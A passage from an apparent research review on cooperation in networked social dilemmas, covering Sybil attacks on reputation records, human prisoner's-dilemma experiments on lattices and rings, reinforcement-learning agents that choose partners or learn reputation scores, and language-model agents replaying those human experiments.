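An agent that holds several names at once can also use them to support each other, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Dues, which require a newcomer to help someone before others will help it, then lose their effect because an owner with two names can have one help the other. The owner loses 1 through one name and gains 3 through the other, or reports a trade that never took place and loses nothing. Both names can acquire good records without helping any outsider.

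One owner can also use several names to imitate independent sources. Suppose a name costs 1.5 and an owner buys five for 7.5. Four of them praise the fifth, which the owner then uses to gain 10 by cheating ten partners before the first complaint appears. The other four still have clean records, so the next fraud costs only the 1.5 for a new name. A fee can still prevent this, but it has to exceed the 10 that a trusted name can gain before anyone complains, and honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

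Limiting each owner to one identifier would remove the problem without such a fee. A record system could also give little weight to praise from names that trade mainly with one another, although honest agents in a tight cluster might then look suspicious. Neither Roberts nor Friedman and Resnick model an owner who uses several names at once, so these remedies rest on the reasoning above.

### How links carry reputation

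The network's links affect what agents know about each other if they learn through gossip, but not if they all consult one public registry.

*Clustering Drives Cooperation on Reputation Networks, All Else Fixed* (David-Barrett, 2022) simulated ten agents, one of them a cheater, with four partners each. Agents listened to gossip from partners they trusted but dealt only with their own partners, so gossip was useful only if the agent sharing it and the agent hearing it were both linked to its subject. There are 59 possible networks of this size and degree, with clustering coefficients from 0% to 70%. The higher the clustering, the fewer interactions it took before cooperating became a better choice than cheating. Above about 30%, this happened before the cheater had met all its partners.

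The simulation is small, and all gossip in it is honest. Its result follows largely from the assumption that only common acquaintances make gossip useful. But the simulation isolates the effect of clustering, because the numbers of agents and links stay the same.

Long-range links help reports reach distant agents accurately, because the reports are passed on fewer times. Suppose 1,000 agents form a ring with ten partners each, and each time a report is passed on, there is a 5% chance that it is reversed by mistake. At the average distance of 50 links, a report is about as reliable as a coin toss. If shortcuts reduce the distance to five links, the report is right about 80% of the time.

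But a report that arrives through a shortcut is harder to check, because two agents joined by a shortcut usually have no partners in common, while neighbours on this ring have between four and eight. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* argues that people often need confirmation from several sources before they believe gossip, which favours clustered networks. It also notes that links between otherwise separate groups bring in independent information. Several neighbours may be repeating what one agent told them, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

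Long-range links are also useful to a defector. If it cheats one of its ten partners on the ring, the victim can directly warn at least four of the others. If its ten partners are in ten distant neighbourhoods, they probably don't know each other, and the defector may be able to cheat all of them before any warning arrives.

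## Experiments with people and bots on networks

Most of the models above assume that agents copy partners who earn more. Experiments with people can test this assumption, and researchers have since repeated several of these experiments with language models. In a typical experiment, each participant is one node of a network, plays a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours for 15 to 60 rounds and earns real money. In most designs, participants must make the same move against all their neighbours in a round.

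### A lattice and a network with hubs

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 Spanish high schools. The researchers placed 625 students on a square lattice with four neighbours each and 604 on a network with hubs, where students had between 2 and 16 neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 each (R), a defector earned 10 against a cooperator (T), and a player whose partner defected earned nothing, whether that player cooperated or defected.

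On both networks, cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40% and then more slowly to about 30%, although simulations predict high cooperation in this game, especially on networks with hubs. The same students also played a version in which their neighbours changed every round, and cooperation there was low from the start. Playing one version may have affected how they played the other, so this comparison is weaker than the one between the two networks.

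The students saw what their neighbours had done and earned, but differences in earnings did not predict their next moves. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many neighbours had cooperated too, while students who had just defected showed no such tendency. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this "moody" conditional cooperation. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) had already shown in a model that a population with many such players cooperates equally often on any network.

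This explains why hubs did not help, since their influence in the simulations came from partners who copied high earners. The screen also showed earnings per link instead of total earnings, which hid a hub's advantage even from players who would have copied the hub.

### Rings on which cooperation lasted

*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) tested the b/c > k rule directly. A participant could spend 10 points per neighbour to give each one 20, 40 or 60 points. Everyone saw their neighbours' moves and total earnings.

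The first experiment had 109 participants from Yale University, arranged in rings of about eight, so each person had two neighbours. They played 50 rounds with a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6. Cooperation stayed high when positions were fixed and declined when the program shuffled them every round. For a group of average size, the published regression implies about 76% cooperation in the second half of the game on fixed rings and 58% on shuffled ones.

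For the second experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 participants online and placed them in rings of about 24. They combined b/c ratios of 2, 4 and 6 with two, four or six neighbours (k), so b/c exceeded k in three of the nine combinations. They also ran those three combinations with shuffled positions. The table shows the cooperation rates that their regressions imply for a group of average size.

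| Condition | Round 1 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ring, b/c above k | 65% | 53% |
| Fixed ring, b/c equal to or below k | 61% | 36% |
| Shuffled ring, b/c above k | 61% | 42% |

Cooperation on the fixed rings with b/c above k fell at first but was stable in the second half of the game, while it kept falling in the other two conditions. A ratio equal to k did no better than a lower one, as the theory predicts.

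Assortment also appeared only where b/c exceeded k on a fixed ring. There, the share of neighbours who cooperated was about 14 percentage points higher for cooperators than for defectors, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% when b/c was at or below k. Such switches break up cooperative clusters and raise the critical b/c ratio. At a switching rate of 5.1%, the critical ratio is 3.35 instead of 2 with two neighbours, and 4.99 instead of 4 with four. b/c still exceeded this higher threshold in all three successful combinations.

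### How both results can be true

Rand and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments did not satisfy b/c > k. For example, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed the moves of 400 people on lattices, where b/c was 3 and each person had four neighbours. Cooperation was far below what simulations had predicted, but the b/c > k rule would not have predicted that cooperation would succeed.

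This explanation doesn't work for the Spanish students. Their payoffs can't be reduced to a cost and a benefit, but the theory has an equivalent ratio for any prisoner's dilemma:

(T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S).

With payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0, this is 17/3, or 5.67. The students had four neighbours on the lattice and 3.13 on average on the other network, so the rule predicts lasting cooperation on both.

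Rand and colleagues suggest that the high-school students may have experimented more with their moves than older participants. With four neighbours, a switching rate of 5.1% raises the critical ratio to 4.99, so a somewhat higher rate would be enough to bring it above 5.67. The experiment also had only one group on each network, so it provides just two independent observations.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues changed the shape of the network but kept the payoffs the same, while Rand and colleagues changed the payoffs and the number of neighbours but used only rings. Shape could therefore matter little while b/c relative to k matters a lot. The studies conflict only on why cooperation declined among the students.

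Even the rule's success on rings doesn't show that people imitate high earners. If b/c exceeds k, one cooperating neighbour is enough to cover the cost of cooperating, so people may keep cooperating as long as they don't lose by it. But most of the Spanish students stopped cooperating even though they could never lose by it, since an exploited cooperator earned zero. Neither explanation fits both experiments without further assumptions.

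### Long-range links and contagion between people

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) tested whether a network's wiring affects cooperation when everyone has five neighbours. Groups of 24 people played a public goods game on five networks, which ranged from separate cliques to a random network. Contributions did not differ significantly between the networks, although the random one had much shorter paths and far less clustering.

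This agrees with Chen's theorem that rewiring does not change the critical ratio if everyone keeps the same number of partners. But the effective b/c was only 2.67, well below k, so the theory predicts cooperation to fail on all five networks. An experiment by Cassar (2007) that included small-world networks has the same weakness, since b/c and k were both 4. To find out whether shortcuts help or harm human cooperation, an experimenter would have to add them to a network where cooperation can last.

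Suri and Watts also placed artificial players among the people. Some always contributed everything and others always contributed nothing. People contributed more next to the generous players and less next to the selfish ones. The two effects were about equally strong. The positive effect reached only direct neighbours. In the simulated ring, a defector at one end of a shortcut started a new patch of defectors at the other. If influence between people fades after one link, a shortcut would mainly affect the person it reaches.

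*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) found that defection spread between neighbours both on fixed networks and on changing ones, where people could change partners, but cooperation spread only on fixed networks. So if cooperation stays high on a changing network, it is probably because of how people choose partners.

### How often people can change partners

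Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic social networks promote cooperation in experiments with humans*, recruited 785 people for 40 sessions with about 20 people each. The ratio b/c was 2, and participants started with 3.25 neighbours on average, so the rule for fixed networks predicts failure. There were four conditions:

- Links never changed.
- The program changed links at random.
- In each round, the program selected 10% of all pairs and let one person in each pair make or break the link.
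- The same happened with 30% of pairs.

The person deciding saw the other's last move. Cooperation declined in the first three conditions and stayed high in the fourth, where people tended to cut links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators.

A cooperator linked to a defector can leave only if the program selects their pair and then lets the cooperator decide. On average, this happens once every 20 rounds in the slow condition (10%) and once every seven in the fast one (30%). In the slow condition, most cooperators would have to stay linked to a defector for longer than the game lasted, or start defecting themselves. Santos and colleagues' simulations had a similar threshold for the speed of partner switching.

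Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, let people in groups of 24 choose which links to propose and delete, at rates that varied between sessions. Even slow rates increased cooperation considerably, and faster ones added progressively less. Who picks the link may help explain why slow updating worked here but failed at 10% in Rand, Arbesman and Christakis's experiment. A player who may change only one link can use it to drop the worst partner, whereas Rand, Arbesman and Christakis's participants had to wait until the program selected the right pair.

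Wang and colleagues' participants mostly avoided forming links with defectors but seldom cut existing links, possibly because of the payoffs. Two linked defectors each earned 1, while a cooperator linked to a defector lost 1. A cooperator with a defecting partner could therefore earn more by defecting too than by cutting the link, which earned nothing. When the researchers changed the payoffs, cooperators did cut links with defectors, and cooperation was higher and lasted longer.

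Letting people switch partners too quickly can also reduce cooperation. In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) studied 1,529 people in 90 networks and found the most cooperation at intermediate rates of switching. When links changed slowly, people kept as many as they could, even with defectors. When links changed quickly, defectors attached themselves to cooperators faster than the cooperators could get away, and people responded by defecting. A platform that makes it easier to find partners may therefore need to make it easier to refuse them too.

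Moving away from defectors is less effective than choosing partners. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move around a partly empty grid and found that this had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, because cooperators at the edge stopped tolerating exploitation. People who move away from a defector can't stop defectors from moving next to them.

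### The dispute over reputation

In most of these experiments, people could change partners and also knew something about how others had behaved. Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018) tried to separate the two in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*. People recruited online started with four partners on average, on either a random or a clustered network. In each round they played, could cut a link, could propose a new one and then accepted or rejected the proposals they had received. There were three information conditions when people looked for new partners:

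- No information about candidates.
- The average past cooperation of their partners' partners.
- The average past cooperation of everyone.

When people could change links in every round, cooperation was close to 100% after two or three rounds in all three conditions. Melamed and colleagues concluded that changing links alone produced the cooperation.

Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2018), in *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks*, object that even people in the first condition had information about others, because they saw each current partner's last move before deciding how to play and whose link to cut. In Cuesta and colleagues' 2015 experiment, one condition withheld this information too, and cooperation declined rapidly. The table compares the two conditions, with details from Tsvetkova (2021), who re-analysed both data sets in *The effects of reputation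 on inequality in network cooperation games*.

| "No reputation" condition | Melamed and colleagues | Cuesta and colleagues, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Online | Laboratory |
| Group size | 19–28 | 17–25 |
| Rounds | 16 | 25 |
| Mutual cooperation (R) | 50 | 7 |
| Defecting against a cooperator (T) | 100 | 10 |
| Cooperating with a defector (S) | −50 | 0 |
| Mutual defection (P) | 0 | 0 |
| Current partners' last moves | Visible | Hidden |
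| Candidates' past moves | Hidden | Hidden |
| Cooperation | Nearly 100% | Rapid decline |

The dispute is partly about what "reputation" means. Melamed and colleagues removed the record that strangers could consult, and cooperation survived. Participants still knew something about their partners' past moves, so Cuesta and colleagues are right that reputation was never removed if the word includes that knowledge. Some of Melamed and colleagues' participants could also choose a separate move for each partner, so direct reciprocity may have helped sustain cooperation too.

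A cooperator that knows which partner defected can gain by replacing that partner with a stranger, even if it knows nothing about the stranger. With Melamed and colleagues' payoffs, a cooperator loses 50 per round by keeping a defector. If 60% of strangers cooperate, a randomly chosen replacement brings an average of 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10 per round. Defectors therefore have a reason to start cooperating before they lose their partners.

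But the experiments also differ in their payoffs. In Cuesta and colleagues' experiment, an exploited cooperator earned zero, the same as without the link, so cooperators gained nothing by cutting links to defectors. Tsvetkova attributes the failure to exclude defectors in the condition without information to both the hidden moves and the payoffs. A better test would use Melamed and colleagues' payoffs and hide the partners' moves.

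*The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation* (Gallo and Yan, 2015) also varied what people knew. Some groups saw a record of everyone's past moves, some saw a map of who was linked to whom, and some saw both. The shared record was crucial for sustaining high cooperation, while the map had no effect on the overall level of cooperation. When people had both, cooperators formed their own community. Highly cooperative people also became hubs, as in Du and Fu's simulations.

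This is compatible with the results of Melamed and colleagues, whose participants cooperated just as much without records of strangers. Cooperation in their experiment was already above 95%, so records could hardly have raised it. Records probably matter more when seeing one's own partners' moves is not enough to achieve near-universal cooperation. Cuesta and colleagues likewise conclude that people need some information to keep cooperation stable, but that more of it adds little. The information may also have to be cheap, since *Know Thy Neighbor* (2014) found that cooperation on changing networks can suffer when people have to pay to learn about others.

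### Ratings that decide who gets chosen

An agent may cooperate because it cares about its rating or because others use ratings to choose partners. In *Partner selection supported by opaque reputation promotes cooperative behavior*, Capraro, Giardini and colleagues (2016) separated these motives in games between pairs of people. Each person could keep 10 cents or give them to the other person, who would receive 20.

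Telling people that their partner would rate them from one to five stars did not increase cooperation, and neither did telling them that high ratings could get them into a well-paid future study. In the third study, people played an ordinary game. Before a second game, they learned that someone would rate their move and that another participant would then use the ratings to choose one of five people to play with.

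| First game | Cooperated in first game | Cooperated in second game | Defectors who switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random partner | 55 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 20 of 49 |
| Apparently chosen partner | 69 of 122 | 85 of 122 | 16 of 53 |

Only three of the 124 people who had cooperated in the first game defected in the second, while about a third of those who had defected switched to cooperation. No group played the ordinary game twice, so practice could explain some of the increase, although cooperation usually falls when people repeat such games. The promised further round never took place. Capraro and colleagues argue that people who suspected this would have responded less, so the true effect may be larger.

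The ratings were informative but depended on who gave them. Cooperators averaged 4.91 stars, while defectors averaged 1.48 from cooperators and 2.80 from other defectors. Every defector with four or five stars got them from another defector. A rating system that doesn't account for the rater's own conduct can therefore make defectors look better than they are.

People also paid more attention to bad ratings than to good ones. They cooperated much less with one-star partners, but treated partners with three or five stars like partners without a rating. When they could choose, 75% picked a five-star partner. Those who picked a lower-rated partner cooperated 35% of the time, compared with 63% for those who picked five stars. Some of the first group may have expected to be cheated, or planned to defect and not cared whom they played.

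Choosing partners by reputation could also widen the gap between rich and poor, because it leaves defectors with few partners. Tsvetkova compared final earnings with and without reputational information in experiments where people chose their partners. Inequality rose in 10 of 23 comparisons, no more often than we would expect by chance. If we leave out groups where nearly everyone cooperated, earnings were more closely related to conduct when people had reputational information in 12 of 15 comparisons.

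### Bots that rearrange links

In Fu and colleagues' model of embedded agents, programmed agents help cooperators by changing the payoffs around them. Bots can also influence who is linked to whom. Shirado and Christakis tested this in *Network engineering using autonomous agents increases cooperation in human groups* (2020), in which 1,024 people in 64 networks played a public goods game. The bots had only local information and intervened when people chose partners. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but with these bots it rose from 60.4% at the start to 79.4% at the end.

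Bots that rearranged links raised cooperation more than bots that played tit-for-tat. In a public goods game, a tit-for-tat bot that punishes a defector also hurts the cooperators around it, whereas a bot that changes links can separate cooperators from defectors. Even a single bot could raise cooperation if it combined several tactics to help clusters of cooperators form.

McKee and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network for this task in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*. Their "social planner" learned in simulated groups which links to recommend making or breaking. It then advised 208 people in 13 groups, who played for real money. These groups ended with 77.7% cooperation, compared with 42.8% in 11 groups whose links never changed. Some or all of this difference could have come from changing links at all, rather than from the planner's particular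 recommendations, so they also tested other ways of recommending links in 24 more groups.

The planner learned to move defectors into small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods, where many of them began to cooperate, whereas earlier strategies separated defectors from cooperators. People who choose partners by reputation do nearly the opposite of what the planner did. A cooperator who follows the planner's advice may have to accept a partner with a bad record and bears the risk of doing so, while the whole group gains if the defector starts to cooperate. Agents that choose partners only for their own benefit are therefore unlikely to find this strategy on their own.

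## Agents trained by reinforcement learning

In the studies below, each agent learns only from its own rewards, whereas the social planner that advised human groups learned on behalf of the whole group.

### Learning without copying

Most of these studies use Q-learning, in which an agent estimates how much reward each move will bring, now and in later rounds. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by trying another. After each move, it adjusts that move's estimate towards the sum of the reward it got and the estimated value of its new situation. If the estimate for defecting is 2 and that sum is 4, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate to 2.2.

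A strategy can spread among such agents without any of them copying it. When one agent changes its behaviour, the moves that earn its partners the most reward may change too, and each partner may then learn the same strategy from its own rewards.

But clusters don't protect cooperation among learners as they do among agents that copy their neighbors. In the earlier ring example, with b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator inside the block earns 4 and would earn 6 by defecting. The defector next to the block earns 3 and would earn 1 by cooperating. Through exploration, both will eventually learn that defecting earns more, and the block will dissolve.

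Defecting would bring an agent less reward if its partners retaliated later, but early in training partners act almost randomly, so the agent has no retaliation to learn from. When partners are assigned at random, its move also doesn't affect whom it meets next. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that two Q-learning agents playing each other learned to defect every time, and so did a population with randomly assigned partners.

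### Choosing partners by their last move

The same researchers then let agents choose. Their payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1, so two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector takes 4 from a cooperator, who gets 0. Each round has two steps:

1. Every agent sees the last move of all the others and picks one of them. The chosen agent can't refuse, and several agents may pick the same one.
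2. The two play one game, each knowing the other's last move.

Each agent has one neural network for choosing partners and another for playing the game. Agents earn rewards only from the game. Because they see only their partner's last move, they can learn just four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy that move (tit-for-tat) or do the opposite. The partner may have made that move against someone else, so tit-for-tat here is a form of indirect reciprocity.

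Over 14 runs, the populations went through four phases:

- **Until about episode 2,500:** agents haven't learned to choose partners well, so a good record brings no advantage and nearly everyone defects.
- **From 2,500:** agents learn to pick cooperators, mostly in order to exploit them.
- **From 5,000:** agents learn to defect against partners that defected last, and exploitation falls. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation is the most common outcome, and 90% of the chosen partners cooperated in their previous game.
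- **From 15,000:** most agents play tit-for-tat, and a large majority of games end in mutual cooperation.

The second phase makes the rest possible. Even a defector prefers to play against a cooperator, so a good record attracts partners before anyone rewards it with cooperation. A popular cooperator plays more games, some of them with other cooperators. The payoffs also help, because an exploited cooperator gets 0, so extra games never reduce its total. With the ordinary donation-game payoffs, it would lose 1 each time it was exploited, and it is unclear whether cooperation would still emerge.

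As more agents play tit-for-tat, defectors earn less and have more reason to stop defecting. But as with a simple image score, an agent that punishes a defector damages its own record, so others choose it less often. Agents that always cooperated avoided this damage and could earn the most, while tit-for-tat players discouraged defection.

### Leaving a bad partner

In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) gave agents less control over who they played with. The program pairs 20 agents at random for 20 rounds. Before each round, either partner can leave, and the program then randomly pairs all the free agents. An agent sees only its current partner's last move. The payoffs are the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0.

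Many agents learned a rule called Out-for-Tat, which means staying with a partner that cooperated and leaving one that defected. They learned it while most of them were still defecting, probably because it is easy to learn. An agent always benefits from staying with a cooperator and loses nothing by leaving a defector. Other agents learned to stay whatever their partner did. Mutual cooperation overtook mutual defection only after about 20,000 episodes. Nearly 80% of agents cooperated by episode 100,000, and the share levelled off at about 85%.

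Leaving defectors is enough to make defection earn less than stable cooperation. A defector whose partners always leave earns 5 when its new partner cooperates and 1 when that partner defects. Half of its new partners would have to cooperate for it to average 3 per round, which is what each agent earns in a stable cooperative pair. Fewer than half do, because cooperators tend to stay in their pairs, which leaves mostly defectors as free agents.

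Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analysed a simpler learner mathematically. It cooperates with a certain probability, whatever its partner did, and adjusts that probability according to its rewards. If partners always stay together or always separate, the population ends in defection from any starting point. If Out-for-Tat governs who stays and a partnership can last two rounds, average learning moves towards cooperation when

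b × V > 2c,

where V is the variance of the agents' probabilities of cooperating.

Suppose half the agents always cooperate and half never do. Half the time, a cooperator's first partner also cooperates and the cooperator keeps it. Otherwise it draws a new one, so its second partner cooperates 75% of the time. A defector always draws a new partner, who cooperates 50% of the time. The difference of 25 percentage points equals the variance in the agents' probability of cooperating, which is 0.25. If instead every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is zero, and keeping a partner that has just cooperated is no better than drawing a new one. Partner choice would therefore do little for a population of identical agents until chance differences in learning made them behave differently.

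V can't exceed 1/4, so by this formula b must be more than 8c. The paper gives a threshold of 4c, which would follow if cooperation had a cost in only one of the two rounds. Longer episodes lower the threshold.

### How much agents need to see

*Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to replicating the 2019 study, though it isn't fully independent, since Musolesi worked on both. Thirty agents chose partners and played for the same payoffs as before, but with less information. Cooperation reached the level of the 2019 study when agents could consult everyone's last move 80% of the time.

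When agents remembered only how each partner had last treated them, fewer than 20% of games ended in mutual cooperation. The share rose to just over 40% when chosen agents also learned from being chosen. Adding one random observer per game, who remembered both players' moves, raised it to over 90%. With 50 agents and one observer, the share was about 85%, and a second observer brought it back above 90%.

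Information also changed the network that agents formed. Without observers, they mostly returned to partners they already knew and chose an average of 1.5 different partners per episode, compared with 4.26 with observers. An agent with so few partners has few others to turn to when one of them starts to defect.

### A public record with random partners

A record raises cooperation much less among learners that can't choose partners. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021), ten Q-learning agents played with random partners, and the program used stern judging to give each agent a public label of 1 or 0. With b/c = 5, a model in which agents copy one another predicts about 70% cooperation, but the learners cooperated barely more than when everyone had the label 0. Even with b/c = 10, cooperation reached only about 40%.

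A good label helps an agent only if others cooperate with agents that have it. At first no one does so consistently, so agents learn to defect, and once everyone ignores the labels, no single agent gains by respecting them. In the 2019 study, exploiters also looked for cooperators, so a good record had some value as soon as agents learned to choose partners. The payoffs and training also differed, so partner choice may not explain the whole gap.

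The 2021 study tested two remedies:

- **Seeding:** some agents follow a fixed rule of cooperating with label 1 and defecting against label 0. When they made up 20% of the population, the others learned the same rule.
- **Introspective rewards:** training combines an agent's actual payoff with what it would earn against a copy of itself. With b = 5, c = 1 and equal weights, an agent that treats both opponents alike loses 0.5 in the real game by cooperating and gains 2 in the imagined one.

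The second remedy makes cooperation rewarding but doesn't determine which label agents should cooperate with. Some agents learned to cooperate with partners labelled 1 and others with partners labelled 0, and cooperation reached only 75%. Either convention works under stern judging if everyone shares it. For example, if all agents cooperate with label 0 and defect against label 1, they all soon have label 0 and cooperate with one another. With introspective rewards, seeding 5% of the agents was enough to establish a shared convention and raise cooperation to at least 90%.

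When agents also had to learn to assign the labels, they needed much more help, since judging others earned them no reward. Cooperation reached 80% only with introspective rewards and half the population seeded. The agents then usually settled on image scoring instead of stern judging.

### Learning to assess and to act

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to do both without seeds or altered rewards. Each of ten agents keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0. A round has three steps:

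1. The agent combines its own scores with those its neighbours share.
2. The program pairs agents at random, and each decides whether to cooperate, partly on the basis of its partner's score.
3. The agent revises its partner's score, using the moves both made in their last two encounters.

Each of the three steps has its own neural network, and the rewards from the game train the networks together. If a score leads to a move that earns a low reward, training changes both how the agent uses scores and how it calculates them.

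In a donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, cooperation was highest on scale-free networks, at 73%, followed by small-world and then fully connected networks. Song and colleagues link this order to earlier simulations in which hubs supported cooperation. But their network carries only gossip. An agent at a hub hears and spreads more gossip but plays no more games than other agents, so it can't gain the payoff advantage that hubs had in those simulations.

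Cooperation fell when the researchers removed gossip and never emerged when they removed the third step. When agents could distort their gossip, cooperation dropped from 73% to 47%.

### A score that reads backwards

On the fully connected network, the agents that Song and colleagues describe cooperate when a partner's score is above −0.3 and defect when it is below −0.6. In between, the chance of cooperation rises with the score. A high score thus brings good treatment, as we would expect. But cooperation lowers the score by about 1 and defection raises it by about 1. Two agents that start at 0 therefore alternate:

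| Round | Score before | Both agents | Payoff each | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Cooperate | 0.2 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | Defect | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Cooperate | 0.2 | −1 |

The agents earn 0.1 per round on average, half of what they would earn by cooperating steadily. In the worked example, the score an agent gives its partner depends on the agent's own last move, so it serves more to track whose turn it is to get which payoff than to judge the partner.

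Song and colleagues argue that this pattern is stable because an agent gains nothing by defecting once. It earns 0.5 and then loses 0.3, which totals 0.2, the same as in a normal cycle. However, they don't consider a partner that always defects. The other agent would keep alternating under the example's rules, so the defector would earn 0.5 every second round, an average of 0.25 per round. Gossip might prevent this, but the example doesn't include it.

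The reversal may not hold on every network. On the scale-free network, cooperation was higher when all scores started at −1 (56%) than when they started at 1 (38%). Song and colleagues take this as a sign that agents there tend to raise cooperators' scores. They also note that agents can interpret the same score differently.

A person who reads such a record as a trust rating could therefore choose agents that defect. To find out what a score means, they would have to compare it with a log of the agents' moves and test how agents respond to different scores. Combining records from two separately trained populations would also be risky, since a high score might indicate cooperation in one and defection in the other.

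Designers can avoid some of this by fixing the meaning of scores in advance. When Song and colleagues placed one learner among nine agents with a preset, conventional scoring rule, it quickly learned to cooperate and earn a good score.

### Population size and training settings

The largest population in any of these experiments had 60 agents. Song and colleagues found that cooperation on scale-free networks fell from 73% with 10 agents to 40% with 30 and 34% with 60. They suspect that gossip takes longer to reach everyone in larger populations, but these populations may also have needed more training than they got.

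Results also depend on how much agents explore. In the 2019 study, more exploration sped up the phases but led to less cooperation, while too little exploration kept agents from cooperating even after twice as many episodes. Leung and colleagues found that mutual cooperation stayed below 80% when they raised the exploration rate from 1% to 5%. Leung and Turrini used a method that explores less as the differences between estimates grow, and they warn that a fixed rate might not produce the same stable pairs.

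Nearly all the games have just two moves. In the one exception, Song and colleagues' agents collected coins on a small grid, and learned reputation improved cooperation only moderately. No experiment restricted learners to playing their neighbours on a fixed network, so we don't know whether long-range links help or harm their cooperation.

In the 2019 study, agents went through thousands of episodes of defection and exploitation before mutual cooperation became the most common outcome. In a simulation, these episodes use only computing time, but if agents learned while trading with real customers, the customers would bear the losses.

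## Language-model agents on fixed networks

Researchers have tested language models on fixed networks, in several cases by repeating an experiment first run with people and having a model make each participant's decisions. Nobody programs these agents to copy, retaliate against or ignore their neighbours, so we have to infer each agent's rule from its moves.

### What an agent reads and how it moves

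*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) includes the full text of its prompts. The first prompt describes the agent as a volunteer in a social experiment, instructs it to earn as much as possible and explains the payoffs with a table and examples. The two moves are called GREEN and BROWN, which makes the model less likely to recognize a prisoner's dilemma and answer from what it has read about the game.

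From the second round on, the prompt lists what each neighbour chose and earned in the previous round, along with the agent's own choice and payoff. For example, an agent with three neighbours may read that two chose GREEN and one chose BROWN, and that its own choice of GREEN earned 14. The agent replies with a colour and a short explanation in a fixed format. The program extracts the colour, calculates everyone's payoffs and writes the next prompts. If the program can't read a reply, it asks again up to ten times and then enters GREEN. This default would inflate cooperation, but it was never used with the model in the main experiments.

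In the prompt, the agents were also told that their neighbours were human, which substantially affected how they behaved. Telling agents that they were students, or giving them a gender, made little difference.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on rings

Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated the ring experiments of Rand and colleagues in an early trial, *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, published in *PLOS ONE* in 2025. The prompt asked the model to pretend to be a human playing a prisoner's dilemma and answer C or D. Rings of eight agents played a longer game with two neighbours each and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6. Rings of 25 played a shorter game, with the ratio and the number of neighbours each set to 2, 4 or 6. Han and colleagues ran each condition five times.

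GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time, whatever the values of b/c and k. It often fell into a two-round cycle that people don't show, and Han and colleagues attribute this cycle to the model itself rather than to its neighbours' moves. An agent that alternates between cooperation and defection cooperates 50% of the time on any network.

GPT-4 cooperated more when partners changed every round than on the fixed ring, whereas people cooperated more on the fixed ring. On the larger rings, GPT-4 cooperated most when agents had few neighbours and b/c was above k. Although this pattern resembles the b/c > k rule, defectors earned more than cooperators in every network condition, including those where the rule favours cooperators. GPT-4's cooperation therefore probably didn't depend on cooperators protecting one another in clusters.

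Han and colleagues also gave single agents four cooperating neighbours, then replaced these with defectors in stages until only one cooperator remained. GPT-4 cooperated at first but had almost stopped by the end, so it did respond to its neighbours. The paper is inconsistent about how Claude and Mixtral responded.

Newer models have replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these results are weak evidence of how current agents behave. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini, among others, but none of the network trials described here used models that recent.

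### The Spanish experiment with language models

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated the Spanish high-school experiment with language models in place of the students, keeping the payoffs, the 625-node lattice and the 604-node network with hubs. On the lattice, they first compared nine open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models' levels of cooperation differed widely, and Qwen3 32B cooperated the most. Versions of Llama models with altered alignment training also behaved differently from the originals.

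For the remaining tests, they chose a Llama 4 model because its average cooperation on the lattice was closest to the students'. This choice partly explains the model's similarity to people on the lattice, so the other conditions are a better test of how closely it matches people. The table shows how often people and agents cooperated, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

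| Condition | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed links | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Network with hubs, fixed links | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
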